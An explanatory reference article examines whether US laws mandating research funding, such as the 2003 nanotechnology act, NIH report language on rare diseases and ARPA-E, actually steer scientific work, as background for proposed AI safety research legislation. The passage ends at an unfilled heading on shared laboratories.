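# Do Laws That Mandate Research Funding Steer a Technical Field? The Evidence and the Case of AI Safety

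## How Congress directs research

A research-directive law orders federal agencies to fund, coordinate or report on research in a named subject, without regulating what anyone may do. The United States Congress has passed such laws for subjects including nanotechnology, energy, rare diseases and climate change. These laws rarely meet much resistance. For example, the House of Representatives approved the 2003 nanotechnology bill by 405 votes to 19.

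The effects of such a law are harder to establish. The funding may draw scientists to topics they would otherwise have left alone. It may build research capacity, meaning the people, laboratories, equipment, data and offices that let a field do work it could not do before. Or it may lead to relabeling, where agencies and scientists put existing or planned work under a new heading and carry on as before. One law can have all three effects in different proportions. Those proportions matter for AI safety research, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, because Congress is considering the same kind of law for that field.

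### From statute to laboratory

Congress decides what the government may do and what it will pay for in separate laws. An authorization, written by the committees responsible for the subject, creates a program and often states how much Congress may spend on it, but provides no money. The money comes from an appropriation, which the House and Senate Appropriations Committees draft each year. Saturno (2023), in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, traces the practice of writing dollar figures into authorizations to the 1920s. Under House and Senate rules, such a figure is a ceiling, and it is at least a recommendation to the appropriators, who can provide less or nothing. They can also fund a program whose authorization has expired, because only the chambers' own rules require one. The two kinds of law need not use the same categories, so it is often hard to tell how much of an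 authorized sum was appropriated.

Appropriators also write reports to accompany their bills. The instructions in these reports, known as report language, usually direct an agency's work in more detail than the bills do. They do not bind agencies as a statute does, but *Appropriations Report Language* (Aherne, 2023) notes that Congress generally expects agencies to comply. Individual members request wording each winter or spring, and outside groups write letters. A subcommittee that does not want a member's request in the bill may put a version of it in the report instead, which is an easy way to accommodate the member.

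The agency then plans its spending. For the 2027 health bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* requires each agency to submit an operating plan within 45 days of enactment. The plan must at least cover every item that has a dollar amount in the law or the committee reports. Subjects that Congress names without a dollar amount do not need their own line, and agency staff have much more discretion over them.

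The next step is the solicitation, a public call for grant proposals on a stated subject. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, reserves money for some calls and not for others, so an agency can respond to Congress with a call that commits no money. For *The Elasticity of Science*, the economist Kyle Myers asked NIH staff where the funded calls come from. They said some follow what he terms soft earmarks, requests that members of Congress attach to the annual appropriations bills. Others fill what the staff called portfolio gaps, areas where NIH had no active grants. One call can combine the two. In 2016 the House committee report asked for research on the Zika virus, and NIH invited proposals for a Zika vaccine in a broader call that also covered drug-resistant bacteria and other emerging viruses. Myers concludes that staff priorities weaken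 Congress's influence at this step.

Panels of outside scientists then score the proposals, and agency officials choose among them. The division of work between panels and officials is changing. Under NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026), most panels discuss only 30 to 35 percent of applications, down from about half. Officials may still fund applications in the middle third, which panels judge competitive but do not discuss. An agency can also reshape its spending at the award stage without changing the total. According to *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), by the Association of American Medical Colleges, NIH committed its whole $35.2 billion budget for outside grants in fiscal year 2026 but made about 56,600 awards, down from 64,000 two years earlier. The number fell partly because NIH paid for more projects in full at the start. Congress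 responded by capping that practice in the 2026 appropriations law.

Finally, scientists decide whether to apply, how to describe their work, and what to publish from it. A laboratory can write a proposal in the language of the call for proposals and still publish the papers it would have produced anyway.

### The nanotechnology law

The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* of 2003 is a convenient example because it used nearly every tool Congress has short of regulation. Nanotechnology is the control of matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometers, where materials often behave differently than they do in bulk. Senator Ron Wyden introduced the bill in January 2003. According to NIH's short legislative history, also titled *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, the House passed the final text by voice vote in November, and President George W. Bush signed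 it on December 3.

The Act ordered the President to run a National Nanotechnology Program with goals, priorities and ways to measure progress. It authorized $3.679 billion over fiscal years 2005 to 2008 for five agencies: the National Science Foundation (NSF), the Department of Energy, NASA, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Environmental Protection Agency. It called for research centers and shared user facilities, an advisory panel, and an outside review by the National Research Council, at first every three years and now every four. It also ordered a research program on ethical, legal and environmental concerns, the part of the law closest to what people now ask for in AI. The concerns it listed included the possible use of nanotechnology to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity".

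Most of this structure existed before the Act. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015) dates the initiative's start to November 1996, when staff from several agencies began meeting informally to compare plans. The White House made them an official working group in 1998. President Clinton included a National Nanotechnology Initiative in his budget for fiscal year 2001, and Congress provided $464 million to eight agencies that year. The agencies set up a coordination office in 2001 through a memorandum among themselves. The Act gave that office a statutory basis but left it dependent on contributions from the member agencies, which came to $3.0 million in 2013. In its 2004 plan for the initiative, the executive branch noted that many of the activities in the Act "were already in progress", and it kept the old name.

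The Act also required an annual report to Congress on what each agency spends. The report's table is a crosscut, which adds up what many agencies say they spend on one subject. There is no central nanotechnology budget. The latest edition, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026), lists totals of $2.25 billion for 2024, an estimated $2.12 billion for 2025 and a requested $1.45 billion for 2026.

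These totals depend on which spending is counted. NASA's figures now include work by its science directorate that the agency did not report in earlier years, so part of any increase comes from the change in reporting. The council's chart of funding since 2001 leaves out $2.9 billion that a federal biomedical agency spent on nanotechnology in 2020, more than the entire initiative reported for 2024. NSF planned to spend $363 million on nanotechnology in 2024, according to its budget request, but the council's later tally was $453 million. The gap may reflect extra awards, or awards that were classed as nanotechnology after they were made, but the tables do not show which.

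### Crediting the law with the trend

Someone who compared the four years before the authorized money began with the four years it covered would find average annual nanotechnology spending up by 90 percent, from about $730 million to $1.38 billion. It would be natural to credit the Act. But spending had more than doubled between 2001 and 2004, before the first authorized year, and growth then slowed. The agencies also differ in a telling way. The final Act authorized money for only five of them. As NIH's summary of the law's impact explains, negotiators deleted the language and funding levels for NIH, and the Department of Defense got no authorization either. Grouping the Congressional Research Service's figures by whether the Act authorized money for the agency gives this:

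| Reported nanotechnology spending ($ millions) | 2001 | 2004 | 2008 | Growth 2001–04 | Growth 2004–08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five agencies with authorized sums | 298 | 587 | 768 | 97% | 31% |
| All other agencies, mainly Defense and NIH | 166 | 402 | 786 | 142% | 96% |
| Total | 464 | 989 | 1,555 | 113% | 57% |

Over the period the law covered, spending grew three times as fast at the agencies without authorized sums as at those with them. The comparison is imperfect because Defense had a nanotechnology program under a separate statute from the year before, NIH was expected to take part regardless, and the Act may have encouraged agencies it did not fund. Still, the table offers little evidence that the authorized sums drove the growth. Those sums ended after 2008, but reported spending rose to $1.9 billion in 2010. The House voted 407 to 6 in 2008 to renew and amend the Act, but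 the Senate never took the bill up.

The same mistake appears in accounts of results. The summary of the National Academies' *Quadrennial Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2025) notes that two decades after the initiative's authorization, the country can claim multiple Nobel Prizes. The council's 2026 report presents the 2025 chemistry prize, for porous crystals called metal organic frameworks, as a mark of progress. According to the same report, researchers first discovered these materials in the late 1980s, over a decade before the initiative existed. Federal agencies funded some of the prize-winning work, so public money very likely helped, but the dates alone don't show whether the initiative or the Act made any difference to it.

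### Measuring steering

The evidence in later sections rests mostly on three techniques. One compares texts. Myers uses an algorithm by Lin and Wilbur (2007) that scores how likely it is that someone interested in one document would want another. Each document gets a weight for every topic, and the score is the sum of the products:

similarity(a, b) = Σ (weight of topic j in a) × (weight of topic j in b)

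A topic's weight in a document rises with how often the document uses it and falls with the topic's frequency f across all documents (the weight includes a factor of √(1/f)). Two papers that repeatedly mention a rare virus therefore score higher than two that repeatedly mention "cells." Myers scores a scientist's past papers against a call to measure how far the scientist would have to move, and against the scientist's new proposal to measure how far they did move. Among applicants, the two scores did not match one for one, so distance from the call is only a rough guide to how far scientists actually move.

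Text scores can mistake relabeling for a real shift in research, since a scientist who describes an old project in a call's vocabulary will look like one who has changed research topics. Standardized subject terms, which the National Library of Medicine assigns with a mix of software and human review, help a little but have errors too. When Myers ran his economics abstract through the software, it classified "elasticity" as the mechanical property of materials.

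A second technique uses a comparison group to estimate what would have happened without the call. Myers matches proposals that went to the same NIH institute and the same family of review panels in the same year, some of which answered a call and some of which did not. He also compares subject terms that appeared in one call with terms that appeared in none. The matching matters because agencies do not choose subjects at random. Congress tends to favor diseases with effective lobbies, and Myers reports evidence that this lobbying tracks both disease burden and scientific opportunity. Those subjects might have grown anyway, so a naive comparison would overstate the call's effect. Staff who fill portfolio gaps pick subjects that scientists have been avoiding, and there a naive comparison would understate the effect.

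Neither technique shows whether a project that an agency counts as nanotechnology, or as safety research, belongs in that category. Someone has to read the project descriptions and judge them one at a time, as government auditors did with the initiative's spending on risk research. Audits are slow, and their results depend on where the reader draws the boundary of the subject, but they are the most direct check on relabeling because a crosscut only repeats the agencies' own classification.

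### An accounting rule

The steps from statute to laboratory suggest a simple way to discount the headline figure in a research law. The rule below is this reference's own device and does not come from the literature:

additional on-topic research = authorized sum × share appropriated × share that is additional × share truly on topic

Additional research is research that would not have happened without the law. Each share is a fraction of the amount counted by the previous one. The third factor is the share of the money received that was additional, and the fourth is the share of that additional money that went to the named subject.

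The nanotechnology Act illustrates the first factors. The five agencies reported spending $2.9 billion on nanotechnology from 2005 to 2008, 79 percent of the $3.679 billion authorized. The share fell from 83 percent in the first year to 75 percent in the last. It also varied widely by agency, with 63 percent at Energy, 86 percent at NSF, and 107 percent at NIST. These are crosscut figures, so they are only a proxy for what Congress appropriated under the Act.

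How much of the $2.9 billion was additional depends on a guess about what the agencies would have spent without the statute. If their spending had stayed at its 2004 level, about $560 million, or 19 percent, was additional. If it had kept growing by about 25 percent a year, as it did before 2005, the agencies would have spent more than they did, and none of the money was additional. That growth rate is too high to assume, since programs that start small seldom keep growing that fast. On the other hand, the share could exceed 19 percent if budgets would have fallen without a statute to protect them. A fair estimate is that less than a sixth was additional, before any discount for projects that were not really nanotechnology.

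The rule assigns zero value to a law that authorizes no money, even if the law's coordination duties or the report language that follows it change how an agency spends its existing budget. It also counts dollars only in the years the law covers, so it leaves out useful work that a laboratory or trained student produces later.

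## The view that targeted money changes what scientists study

The third factor in the accounting rule, the share of the money that pays for additional research, depends on how scientists respond to a call for proposals. On one view, they respond much as other people do to a change in pay. Scientists need grants to run their laboratories and have some freedom over what to study. When an agency reserves money for a subject, the expected reward for working on it rises, so more scientists propose projects on it, and papers follow within a few years.

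Myers writes this reasoning down as a model of a scientist deciding whether to answer a call:

payoff from entering = W(s, p, n, X, ξ) − C(s, X, ξ)

W is what the scientist can expect to win, and C is the cost of entering. Both depend on s, the similarity between the scientist's past work and the call. The money available is p, and the expected number of rivals is n. X covers recorded features of the call, such as the year and the NIH institute, and ξ covers anything else scientists value that is missing from the data, such as how promising the subject looks.

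If Congress puts more money into a subject, some scientists whose work was slightly too distant to make applying worthwhile will now apply. The added competition lowers each applicant's chance of winning. If both the money and the number of applicants double, each applicant's expected winnings stay about the same, but the agency has twice as many proposals on the subject to choose from. How many scientists move depends on how hard it is to change direction, and Myers finds that even a small change takes a substantial amount of money.

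Officials who run these programs also think that open competition misses some subjects. Myers quotes Thomas Insel, then director of the National Institute of Mental Health, on why the institute issued calls for proposals with dedicated funding. One reason was to support high-risk work that might do badly in ordinary review, and another was to "open up fields that have been relatively neglected".

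For a law to steer research this way, Congress's priorities have to influence which grants agencies award, and those grants have to change what scientists publish. The best evidence on the first step comes from rare disease research, and the newest evidence on the second comes from energy research.

### From Congress to grants

Rare diseases make a good test because there are many of them and Congress singles out only some. In *Can Private Money Buy Public Science* (2015), Hegde and Sampat followed 955 of them from 1998 to 2008. For each disease and year, they recorded how much advocacy groups spent on lobbying, how often the appropriations committees urged NIH in their reports to support research on the disease, and how much new grant money NIH awarded. They found the grants with a keyword search and compared its totals for 33 diseases with NIH's own figures. The lobbying data cover 52 groups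 that each spent at least $10,000 on lobbying in at least one six-month period, including the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation and the Huntington's Disease Society of America.

In one of Hegde and Sampat's models, doubling a group's lobbying predicted about 31 percent more mentions of its disease in congressional committee reports the following year. The link appears in both the House and the Senate reports. Across diseases, the committees also tended to name those that killed more people and had more published research. But when Hegde and Sampat compared each disease only with itself over time, deaths and publications stopped predicting mentions in their linear models, and lobbying predicted them more strongly. Permanent differences between diseases account for more than half of the variation in mentions. Congress seems to name largely the same diseases each year, and changes in the list were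 associated with changes in lobbying.

The next step runs from mentions to money. NIH awards some grants in response to its own solicitations and others for projects that scientists propose unprompted. Solicitations come in two main kinds: requests for applications, which reserve money, and program announcements, which usually don't. Hegde and Sampat estimated how much NIH's spending on a disease changed in the year after a mention, separately for each kind of grant:

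| New NIH money for the disease | Estimate (standard error) | Approximate change per extra mention | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All grants | 0.054 (0.031) | +6% | −1% to +12% |
| All solicited grants | 0.165 (0.060) | +18% | +5% to +33% |
| Program announcements only | 0.214 (0.061) | +24% | +10% to +40% |
| Unsolicited grants | 0.047 (0.043) | +5% | −4% to +14% |

The percentages are calculated as if each estimate were the effect of one more mention. But the caption in the study's appendix describes mentions as logged, though the row label does not. If they are logged, going from no mentions to one would be associated with about 12 percent more solicited money, not 18 percent.

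Only the solicited grants show a clear response, which makes sense because agency staff write the calls for them, while scientists choose the subjects of unsolicited proposals. NYU Stern's *Prof. Deepak Hegde's research on the impact of lobbying on NIH funding* (2014) attributes the response to NIH's dependence on the appropriators for its budget. NIH staff also told Myers that members' offices often follow up the written requests with phone calls and visits. A mention in a report may therefore partly reflect pressure that the report doesn't record.

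The estimates are reasonably consistent with each other. *Can Private Money Buy Public Science* reports in its abstract that solicited grants make up less than a third of NIH's grants, so an 18 percent rise in them would raise the total by up to 6 percent, which is about what the table shows for all grants. The estimates also show no sign that NIH simply moved existing disease grants under a new call. Unsolicited money for the same disease would then have fallen, but the estimate for it is slightly positive.

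The largest estimate is for program announcements, which usually reserve no money. This fits Myers's model less well. In the model, the available money draws scientists in, so calls without any should have less effect. Perhaps scientists read an announcement as a sign that staff will favor the subject when choosing among well-scored proposals. Or they may attach the announcement's number to projects they would have submitted anyway, although unsolicited grants should then have dropped.

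Lobbying and mentions together account for a modest 3 to 15 percent of NIH's new spending on rare diseases, according to NYU Stern's *New Research Finds that Special Interest Lobbying Does Influence NIH Research Funding*. Combining the linear estimates suggests that a single group that permanently doubled its lobbying could expect about one extra mention every six years and roughly 1 percent more NIH money for its disease. These figures are averages over very different diseases. Solicited grants average $2.1 million, compared with $1.0 million for unsolicited ones, and more often pay for research centers, so the mentions may influence the kind of project as well as its subject.

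### Did Congress pick winners?

Congress may have named diseases on which research was already growing quickly, much as it passed the nanotechnology Act after spending had begun to rise.

Hegde and Sampat address part of this problem by comparing each disease only with itself over time, which removes any lasting differences in scientific promise or political appeal. They also remove changes common to all diseases in a given year. To account for changes within a disease, they control for the previous year's deaths, hospital use, NIH grants and publications, weighting publications by journal influence. The solicited-grant estimate barely changes, from 0.165 to 0.167, when they instead count papers over five years and drop hospital use.

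These controls rely on past paper counts, but lobbyists and legislators can act on news before it appears in the literature. Hegde and Sampat list scientific advances covered in the press for 12 diseases, including Rett syndrome, a disorder of brain development. They date the Rett advance, the discovery of the gene responsible, to 1999. The number of papers on Rett syndrome stayed close to 50 a year through 2000 and then jumped to 122 in 2001. An advocacy group that went to Congress in 1999 or 2000 would have known about an opportunity that was not reflected in the previous year's paper count. Counts for some other diseases rise so abruptly, from none or a handful to dozens, that the increase may partly reflect when indexers started using the disease's name.

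Lobbying is particularly effective when it coincides with a scientific advance or a rise in deaths, according to NYU Stern's summary of the findings. Hegde and Sampat argue that lobbyists may be giving Congress useful information about where research could succeed, so their influence need not distort science. That may well be right, but the timing weakens the case that the money led to research that would not have happened otherwise. If a disease had just become a promising subject, scientists had a reason to apply to study it without a call for proposals.

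The unsolicited grants offer a rough check. If scientific promise explained the whole pattern, scientists should have submitted more of their own proposals on the same diseases, and unsolicited money should have risen about as much as solicited money. It rose less, which suggests that the mentions had a real effect. But the gap between the two estimates is only about 1.6 times its standard error (if they are independent), so chance could plausibly explain it. Report language probably does move solicited money toward the named diseases, but the 18 percent figure is more likely too high than too low.

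### Who gains and who loses

The sociologist Rachel Kahn Best followed 53 diseases from 1989 to 2007 and found that those with strong advocacy organizations received millions of dollars more than others. Over roughly that period, the number of large disease nonprofits grew from about 400 to more than 1,000, according to Healio's *Patient-led advocacy changed distribution of medical research funding* (2012).

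Mic's *Want National Institutes Of Health Research Funding* reports that for every $1,000 spent on lobbying for a disease, NIH and the Department of Defense spent $25,000 more on it the next year. Lobbying budgets are tiny next to research budgets, so even a 25-to-1 ratio can mean a small percentage increase in funding. For a disease that receives $100 million a year, an extra $200,000 of lobbying would bring in $5 million, or 5 percent more.

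Best also found that advocates changed how Congress judged who deserved money. HIV/AIDS research received far more than research on any other disease, so almost every other group could argue that its disease was underfunded per death. According to The Society Pages, legislators came to see patients, rather than researchers, as the beneficiaries of research funding, and the number of deaths became a main basis for dividing it.

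Lung and liver cancer received smaller annual funding increases than Best's model predicted from their deaths and advocacy. She attributes the shortfall to stigma, because many people link these cancers to smoking and drinking. Pancreatic cancer is at a disadvantage because patients often die too soon after diagnosis to campaign. Best also found that advocacy drew money away from diseases that affect women and Black people.

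These losses may not have been cuts, since NIH's budget was growing quickly during Best's period. Richard Klausner, a former director of the National Cancer Institute, argues in CancerNetwork's *cancer advocates actively influence biomedical funding* that advocates affected the total research budget much more than its division among diseases. If he is right, a favored disease could gain without taking money from the others. Such gains are harder now that NIH is making fewer awards. When the total is flat, money for a newly named subject has to come from elsewhere in the budget.

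Telling an agency to follow a general principle may change its spending less than naming a subject. In the 1990s, after complaints that NIH's spending did not match the harm that diseases cause, Congress ordered a review of how the agency divides its money. A reallocation followed, but *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease burdens* (2024) still finds only a weak relation between spending and harm. A named disease has patients and lobbyists who can check whether the money arrived, while no particular group lobbies for spending to match harm across all diseases.

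### From grants to topics

This evidence covers where the money went, but it can't show whether scientists did anything different with it, because Hegde and Sampat's keyword search would also pick up proposals that had only been relabeled.

*Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) examines whether researchers who won grants from the Department of Energy and NSF moved toward the subject of the grant in their later papers. According to the Sloan Foundation, the project behind the study planned to follow researchers over time through Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of scientific publications.

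The estimate uses two comparisons. The first compares the text of a scientist's publications with the topic of the grant, before and after the award. The second compares the winner with matched scientists who serve as controls. Suppose battery research becomes fashionable and everyone in materials science starts writing about it. The papers of a scientist who won a battery grant would then drift toward its topic even without the money. The matched scientists should drift as well, so the estimated effect of the grant is how much further the winner moves than they do.

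Popp and colleagues find that after funding, grant winners' research becomes more similar to the grant topic than the controls' research does. The shift appears in published work, which takes more effort to change than the wording of a proposal, although relabeling could still account for some of it.

The effect is largest for the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), which funds what Lowry, in *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (2026), calls high-risk, high-payoff energy projects. General calls for proposals from NSF's traditional directorates, which fund broad areas such as engineering, have a smaller effect. Popp and colleagues note that ARPA-E tries to attract scientists new to clean energy, and conclude that such efforts can succeed.

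General and targeted calls also create different incentives. A general call funds good proposals on almost anything within a wide field, so scientists can apply with the work they already do and have no reason to change direction. A call on a narrow problem funds only scientists willing to work on that problem.

Part of the difference probably comes from what the winners studied before the award. A battery chemist who wins a general grant to continue studying batteries can hardly move closer to the topic, while a ceramics researcher who wins an award to build a battery component will show a large movement simply by carrying out the project. So the ranking shows which programs brought in people from outside the subject, but it is a weaker measure of how strongly each program influenced a given scientist. Bringing in outsiders may be the more useful result anyway for a legislator who wants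 more people working on a subject. This also means that two laws authorizing the same sum could have very different effects, depending on whether the agency runs a dedicated program or adds the subject to an open competition.

### Whether the winners speak for the field

Grant winners choose to apply, and agencies choose them, so they are not typical scientists. Matching accounts for differences that show up in a publication record, but it can't account for plans. A scientist who has already decided to move into solar cells has a good reason to apply for a solar grant and will publish on solar cells afterward, while a control with the same past papers but no such plan will not. The estimated effect of the grant would include this whole difference, even if the scientist would have found other money and made the same move.

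The comparison between programs partly addresses the concern that grant winners were already planning to change topics. Scientists with such plans can also apply to general calls, and probably do. If their plans explained the whole shift, winners of general grants should also have shifted a good deal, but they shifted less. The gap between ARPA-E and the general calls is therefore more persuasive evidence than the average effect. It isn't decisive, because an agency that looks for newcomers may also be good at finding people who were about to move.

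A different control group would help. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026), a study of NSF's education grants, compares scholars who have won their first award with scholars who will win one later. This removes much of the difference between people who win grants and people who never do. The study measures the number of papers, their citations and the standing of the journals, but a researcher could apply the same design to topics. Timing would still be a problem, since scientists may win a grant in the year they were ready to change topics anyway.

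Even a sound estimate for winners would not settle what happened to the field. Its average movement has two parts:

movement of the field = (share funded × movement of the funded) + (share unfunded × movement of the unfunded)

If a program funds 5 percent of a field and moves those scientists a fifth of the way toward the subject, the field as a whole moves 1 percent of the way, provided nobody else changes. Some unfunded scientists might leave the subject because the winners have made it crowded, or because their own grants lost out to the new priority. Others might start work on the subject before they have any money for it, to prepare for the next call for proposals. Using this second group as controls would understate the program's effect.

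Some evidence suggests that a funder's signals reach people without grants. *Science under Threat* (2026) reports that after NSF began restricting certain words in its grants, economists used those words less in their working papers. The drop also appeared in papers that did not acknowledge NSF funding, which is hard to explain unless economists were thinking about their careers and future applications. The restrictions were a political threat rather than an offer of money, and people may react more strongly to threats. They also concerned vocabulary, which is much easier to change than a research program. Still, the result suggests that the second term in the formula is not zero.

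Another approach is to measure the whole field's output rather than that of individual scientists. Popp's *Economic Analysis of Scientific Publications and Implications for Energy Research and Development* (2016) combined data on government spending with publications on alternative energy technologies, allowing for the years it takes for funding to produce papers. It found that more government money leads to more publications. This measure includes scientists whom the grant winners displaced or inspired, so it is closer to what Congress wants to know. The drawback is that it has no matched group of scientists for comparison. Energy prices and environmental policy affect both public and private research spending, so when oil becomes expensive, Congress, companies and scientists may all turn to alternatives at once, and it is hard to tell how many of the new papers resulted from government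 funding.

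## The view that the lasting effect is institutions and trained people

Popp and colleagues found that energy researchers changed topics for grants, but scientists who do this can change back when the grant ends. Another defense of research-directive laws therefore emphasizes the institutions and trained people they leave behind more than the topics they fund. Congress can create an agency, a shared laboratory or a permanent office, with staff, equipment and users who will argue for next year's budget. Such a body can support a subject long after the law's sponsors have left Congress, and the students who train there take their skills to jobs and grants that the law did not cover. If this view is right, the later work that the accounting rule leaves out may be the most important part of the law's effect.

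### An agency with its own rules

ARPA-E is the main modern example. A National Academies report, *Rising Above the Gathering Storm*, recommended it, and Congress authorized it in August 2007 with $300 million for the following fiscal year, but the agency had no money until 2009. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General (2026), it began operating that year with $15 million and then received $400 million from the Recovery Act, the economic stimulus law.

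The U.S. Code's *Advanced Research Projects Agency—Energy* (2017) gives the agency's program directors unusual power. Each one holds workshops with outside experts, sets a technical goal, calls for proposals, chooses projects on merit and monitors them. Directors serve terms of up to three years, which the agency can renew. The agency's head can hire scientists and engineers outside civil service rules and pay them more than most federal employees earn.

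Outside reviewers still read the proposals, but their scores do not bind the program director. Goldstein and Kearney (2020) write in *Know when to fold 'em* that most public funders leave a project alone once they have funded it, while ARPA-E's staff can abandon, shrink or expand it. In a separate analysis of the agency's selection data, Goldstein and Kearney found that program directors favored proposals on which reviewers disagreed, and that this did not significantly hurt the projects' short-term performance.

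A program on power electronics shows how closely staff follow the work. It funded 14 projects on semiconductors that might replace silicon in high-voltage equipment. The program director's team contacted each project at least ten times a year, including quarterly reviews and site visits. The agency canceled two of the projects within two years.

The statute also protects the agency from its parent department. Its head reports directly to the Secretary of Energy, and its budget request and appropriation are separate from the department's, so officials elsewhere can't quietly absorb its money. To protect the department's basic research arm, the Office of Science, the 2007 law barred any money for ARPA-E in 2008 unless that office received an increase that at least matched inflation. Congress dropped that condition in 2011. Applicants must disclose earlier investment in the technology they propose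 to study, and the agency must explain to Congress any project in an area that industry is already pursuing. Few research laws guard so directly against paying for work that would have happened anyway.

These protections have been tested. The authorized sums ran out after fiscal year 2013, and Congress did not replace them until December 2020, according to the amendment history in the U.S. Code, but it kept funding the agency in between. President Trump repeatedly proposed eliminating ARPA-E in his first term, but Congress raised its budget to $425 million by 2020. The Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025) lists $460 million for both 2024 and 2025 and requests $200 million for 2026. The agency was still starting programs in December 2026, when Patel (2026) reported in *ARPA-E Launches FASTER to Accelerate the Discovery of Breakthrough Energy Technologies* on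 a new approach to exploratory research that aims partly to cultivate scientific talent. The federal AI center, which the executive branch set up in 2023 without a statute, started with none of these protections.

### What the 2017 review could measure

Congress wrote an outside evaluation into the law. After six years of operation, the National Academies were to judge the agency's progress and recommend whether to continue it. The committee behind the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) used agency records, case studies and consultations with staff. It also commissioned Anna Goldstein to compare ARPA-E's awards with those of the Office of Science and of the Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy, which funds more applied work. The National Academies reported these results:

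| Source of award | Awards with at least one paper | Awards with at least one patent | Money awarded per patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARPA-E | 44% | 13% | $8.2 million |
| Office of Science | 27% | 2% | $18.1 million |
| Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy | 18% | 5% | $28.4 million |

ARPA-E awards led Office of Science awards in papers, but they were also larger and slightly longer, and the lead disappears once the analysis accounts for those differences. The lead in patents is more robust, although the Office of Science would not be expected to match it because it funds basic research. ARPA-E awards also had about three times the odds of producing a patent compared with awards from the applied office, which is a more informative comparison.

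These figures describe how productive the projects were. They don't show what the same scientists would have done with other money, or what the department would have funded without ARPA-E. The committee did no benefit-cost analysis because the data did not allow one. It concluded that nobody could yet measure how far the agency had advanced its statutory goals, such as reducing energy imports and emissions. New energy technologies take decades to reach the market, and the committee had about three years of completed projects to examine. It found no sign that the agency was failing, but that is a fairly weak test for a six-year-old program.

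Later totals for ARPA-E suggest how much an early evaluation misses. By 2016, 45 projects had attracted $1.25 billion in private money, and 36 had led to new companies. Hiar (2026), in *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns*, reports totals from the Academies' second review, published in August 2026. By then, ARPA-E had provided more than $4.2 billion to over 1,700 projects, or roughly $2.5 million each. At least 173 companies had formed as a result and raised $15.2 billion from private investors. The Association of American Universities (AAU 2026) counts 1,240 patents from ARPA-E projects. That is one patent for every $3.4 million in funding, less than half the cost per patent in the 2017 figures, though the two counts may follow different rules.

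### How much credit the agency deserves

Congress requested the second review in the Energy Act of 2020, and the National Academies asked the committee to evaluate the benefits "attributable to ARPA-E's portfolio". ARPA-E paid for the study. Two committee members had declared conflicts of interest. One advised an investor in companies that ARPA-E had funded, and the other managed laboratory staff who had ARPA-E grants. The Academies judged both conflicts unavoidable because they wanted members with that experience.

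The headline totals do not show how much credit ARPA-E deserves. AAU's sheet listed the same 173 companies five months before the review appeared, so the number probably comes from the agency's own records. It also counts what happened after an award, whatever the cause. C3 Solutions' *ARPA-E* (2026), a policy paper that supports the agency, describes the geothermal company Fervo Energy, which was founded in 2017 and received $1.2 million from ARPA-E in 2019 for sensing technology. Fervo developed much of its core drilling technology with private capital. The grant may well have been important, but crediting the agency with everything Fervo has raised since would overstate its role.

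The review's better evidence comes from comparing companies that won ARPA-E awards with applicants the agency turned down. According to Lowry, the winners had more patents and more follow-on funding in later years. But program directors' job is to spot promising companies, so some of the winners would have done better even without the money.

An earlier study suggests that the choice of comparison group matters a great deal. Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* (2020) describes how Goldstein and colleagues compared 25 startups from the agency's first group of awards with 1,262 other clean-energy startups of the same age on survival, acquisitions, stock market listings and venture capital. The ARPA-E startups did better than rejected applicants, but no better than startups with grants from the department's applied office or startups with neither kind of grant. The 2026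 review compared ARPA-E's startups with rejected applicants, the group that made the agency look best in the earlier study.

The evidence for an effect on patents is much stronger. The ARPA-E startups patented at about twice the rate after their awards, and they had significantly more patents than any of the comparison groups. The study included only 25 ARPA-E startups, so it could easily have missed a moderate business advantage. David Danielson, the agency's first program director, objected that it also left out companies that grew out of university projects, such as the battery maker QuantumScape, and $230 million in venture capital. Goldstein replied that the study covered only companies that existed at the time of the award so that it compared similar companies. ARPA-E very likely caused some inventions, but there is less reason to believe it caused most of the private investment that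 followed.

To look for effects beyond the award winners, the 2026 committee also measured whether later patents clustered around the technologies that ARPA-E had funded. Clustering increased significantly for about 40 percent of awards and did not change significantly for just over half. Grist describes the increase as other companies entering a field after a startup proves that a technology works. That could be right, but the same pattern would appear if program directors were good at picking fields that were about to grow. Many early grants went to solar panels and lithium-ion batteries, and Chinese investment in manufacturing transformed both industries. C3 Solutions acknowledges that the agency's effect is hard to separate from such trends.

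Better records would make ARPA-E's impact easier to assess. In 2017 the National Academies urged the agency to start tracking award winners for at least ten years after their funding ended, and warned that delay would make the assessment harder. Nine years later, the second committee was still recommending that ARPA-E improve how it measures its broader impact.

### Did the agency create a community?

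There is less evidence on people. Data on papers, patents, investment and new firms leave out the graduate students who learned a technique on an ARPA-E project and the program directors who took what they learned to their next jobs. The 2017 committee considered whether the agency had created new research communities, and its answer was mostly discouraging.

The agency did introduce people from different fields to each other. One solar program brought together engineers who concentrate sunlight to make heat and semiconductor scientists who turn it into electricity. Howard Branz, a program director, told the committee that the two groups had not talked to each other before. A battery program brought in specialists in acoustic monitoring, a technique usually associated with geology. But the National Academies found little evidence that such a community would last without funding, and no case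 of one forming without a program director's influence.

The committee contrasted this with DARPA, the military agency on which Congress modeled ARPA-E. DARPA has supported some research communities for decades, until industry or other agencies could sustain them. ARPA-E's projects and its program directors' terms each last about three years. Some grant recipients worried that the agency would lose interest in their project when its program director left. Rotating program directors keeps the agency flexible but may make it worse at building a field. Legislators who mainly want trained people would probably do better to fund fellowships, long-lived centers or shared equipment.

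### Shared laboratories

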